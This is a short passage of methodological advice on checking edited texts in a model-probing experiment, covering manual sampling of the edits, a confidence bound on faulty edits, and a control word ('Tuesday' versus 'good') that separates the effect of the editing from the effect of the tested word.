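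Finally, someone has to read the edited texts. A sample of 20 from each end of the axis is a reasonable start, because the largest edits are usually there. The reader should check whether each text is grammatical, whether the feature really changed and whether anything else changed with it. Even if 20 texts have no faults, up to about 14% of all the edited texts could still be faulty at the 95% confidence level. If some are faulty, the analyst can leave them out and see whether the curve in the sample changes.

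A control word helps separate the effect of the tested word from the effect of the editing. If appending "good" lowers the average logit by 0.9 and appending "Tuesday" in the same way lowers it by 0.8, most of the drop probably comes from the broken sentences. The analyst should then find a better way to insert the word before drawing conclusions about "good".
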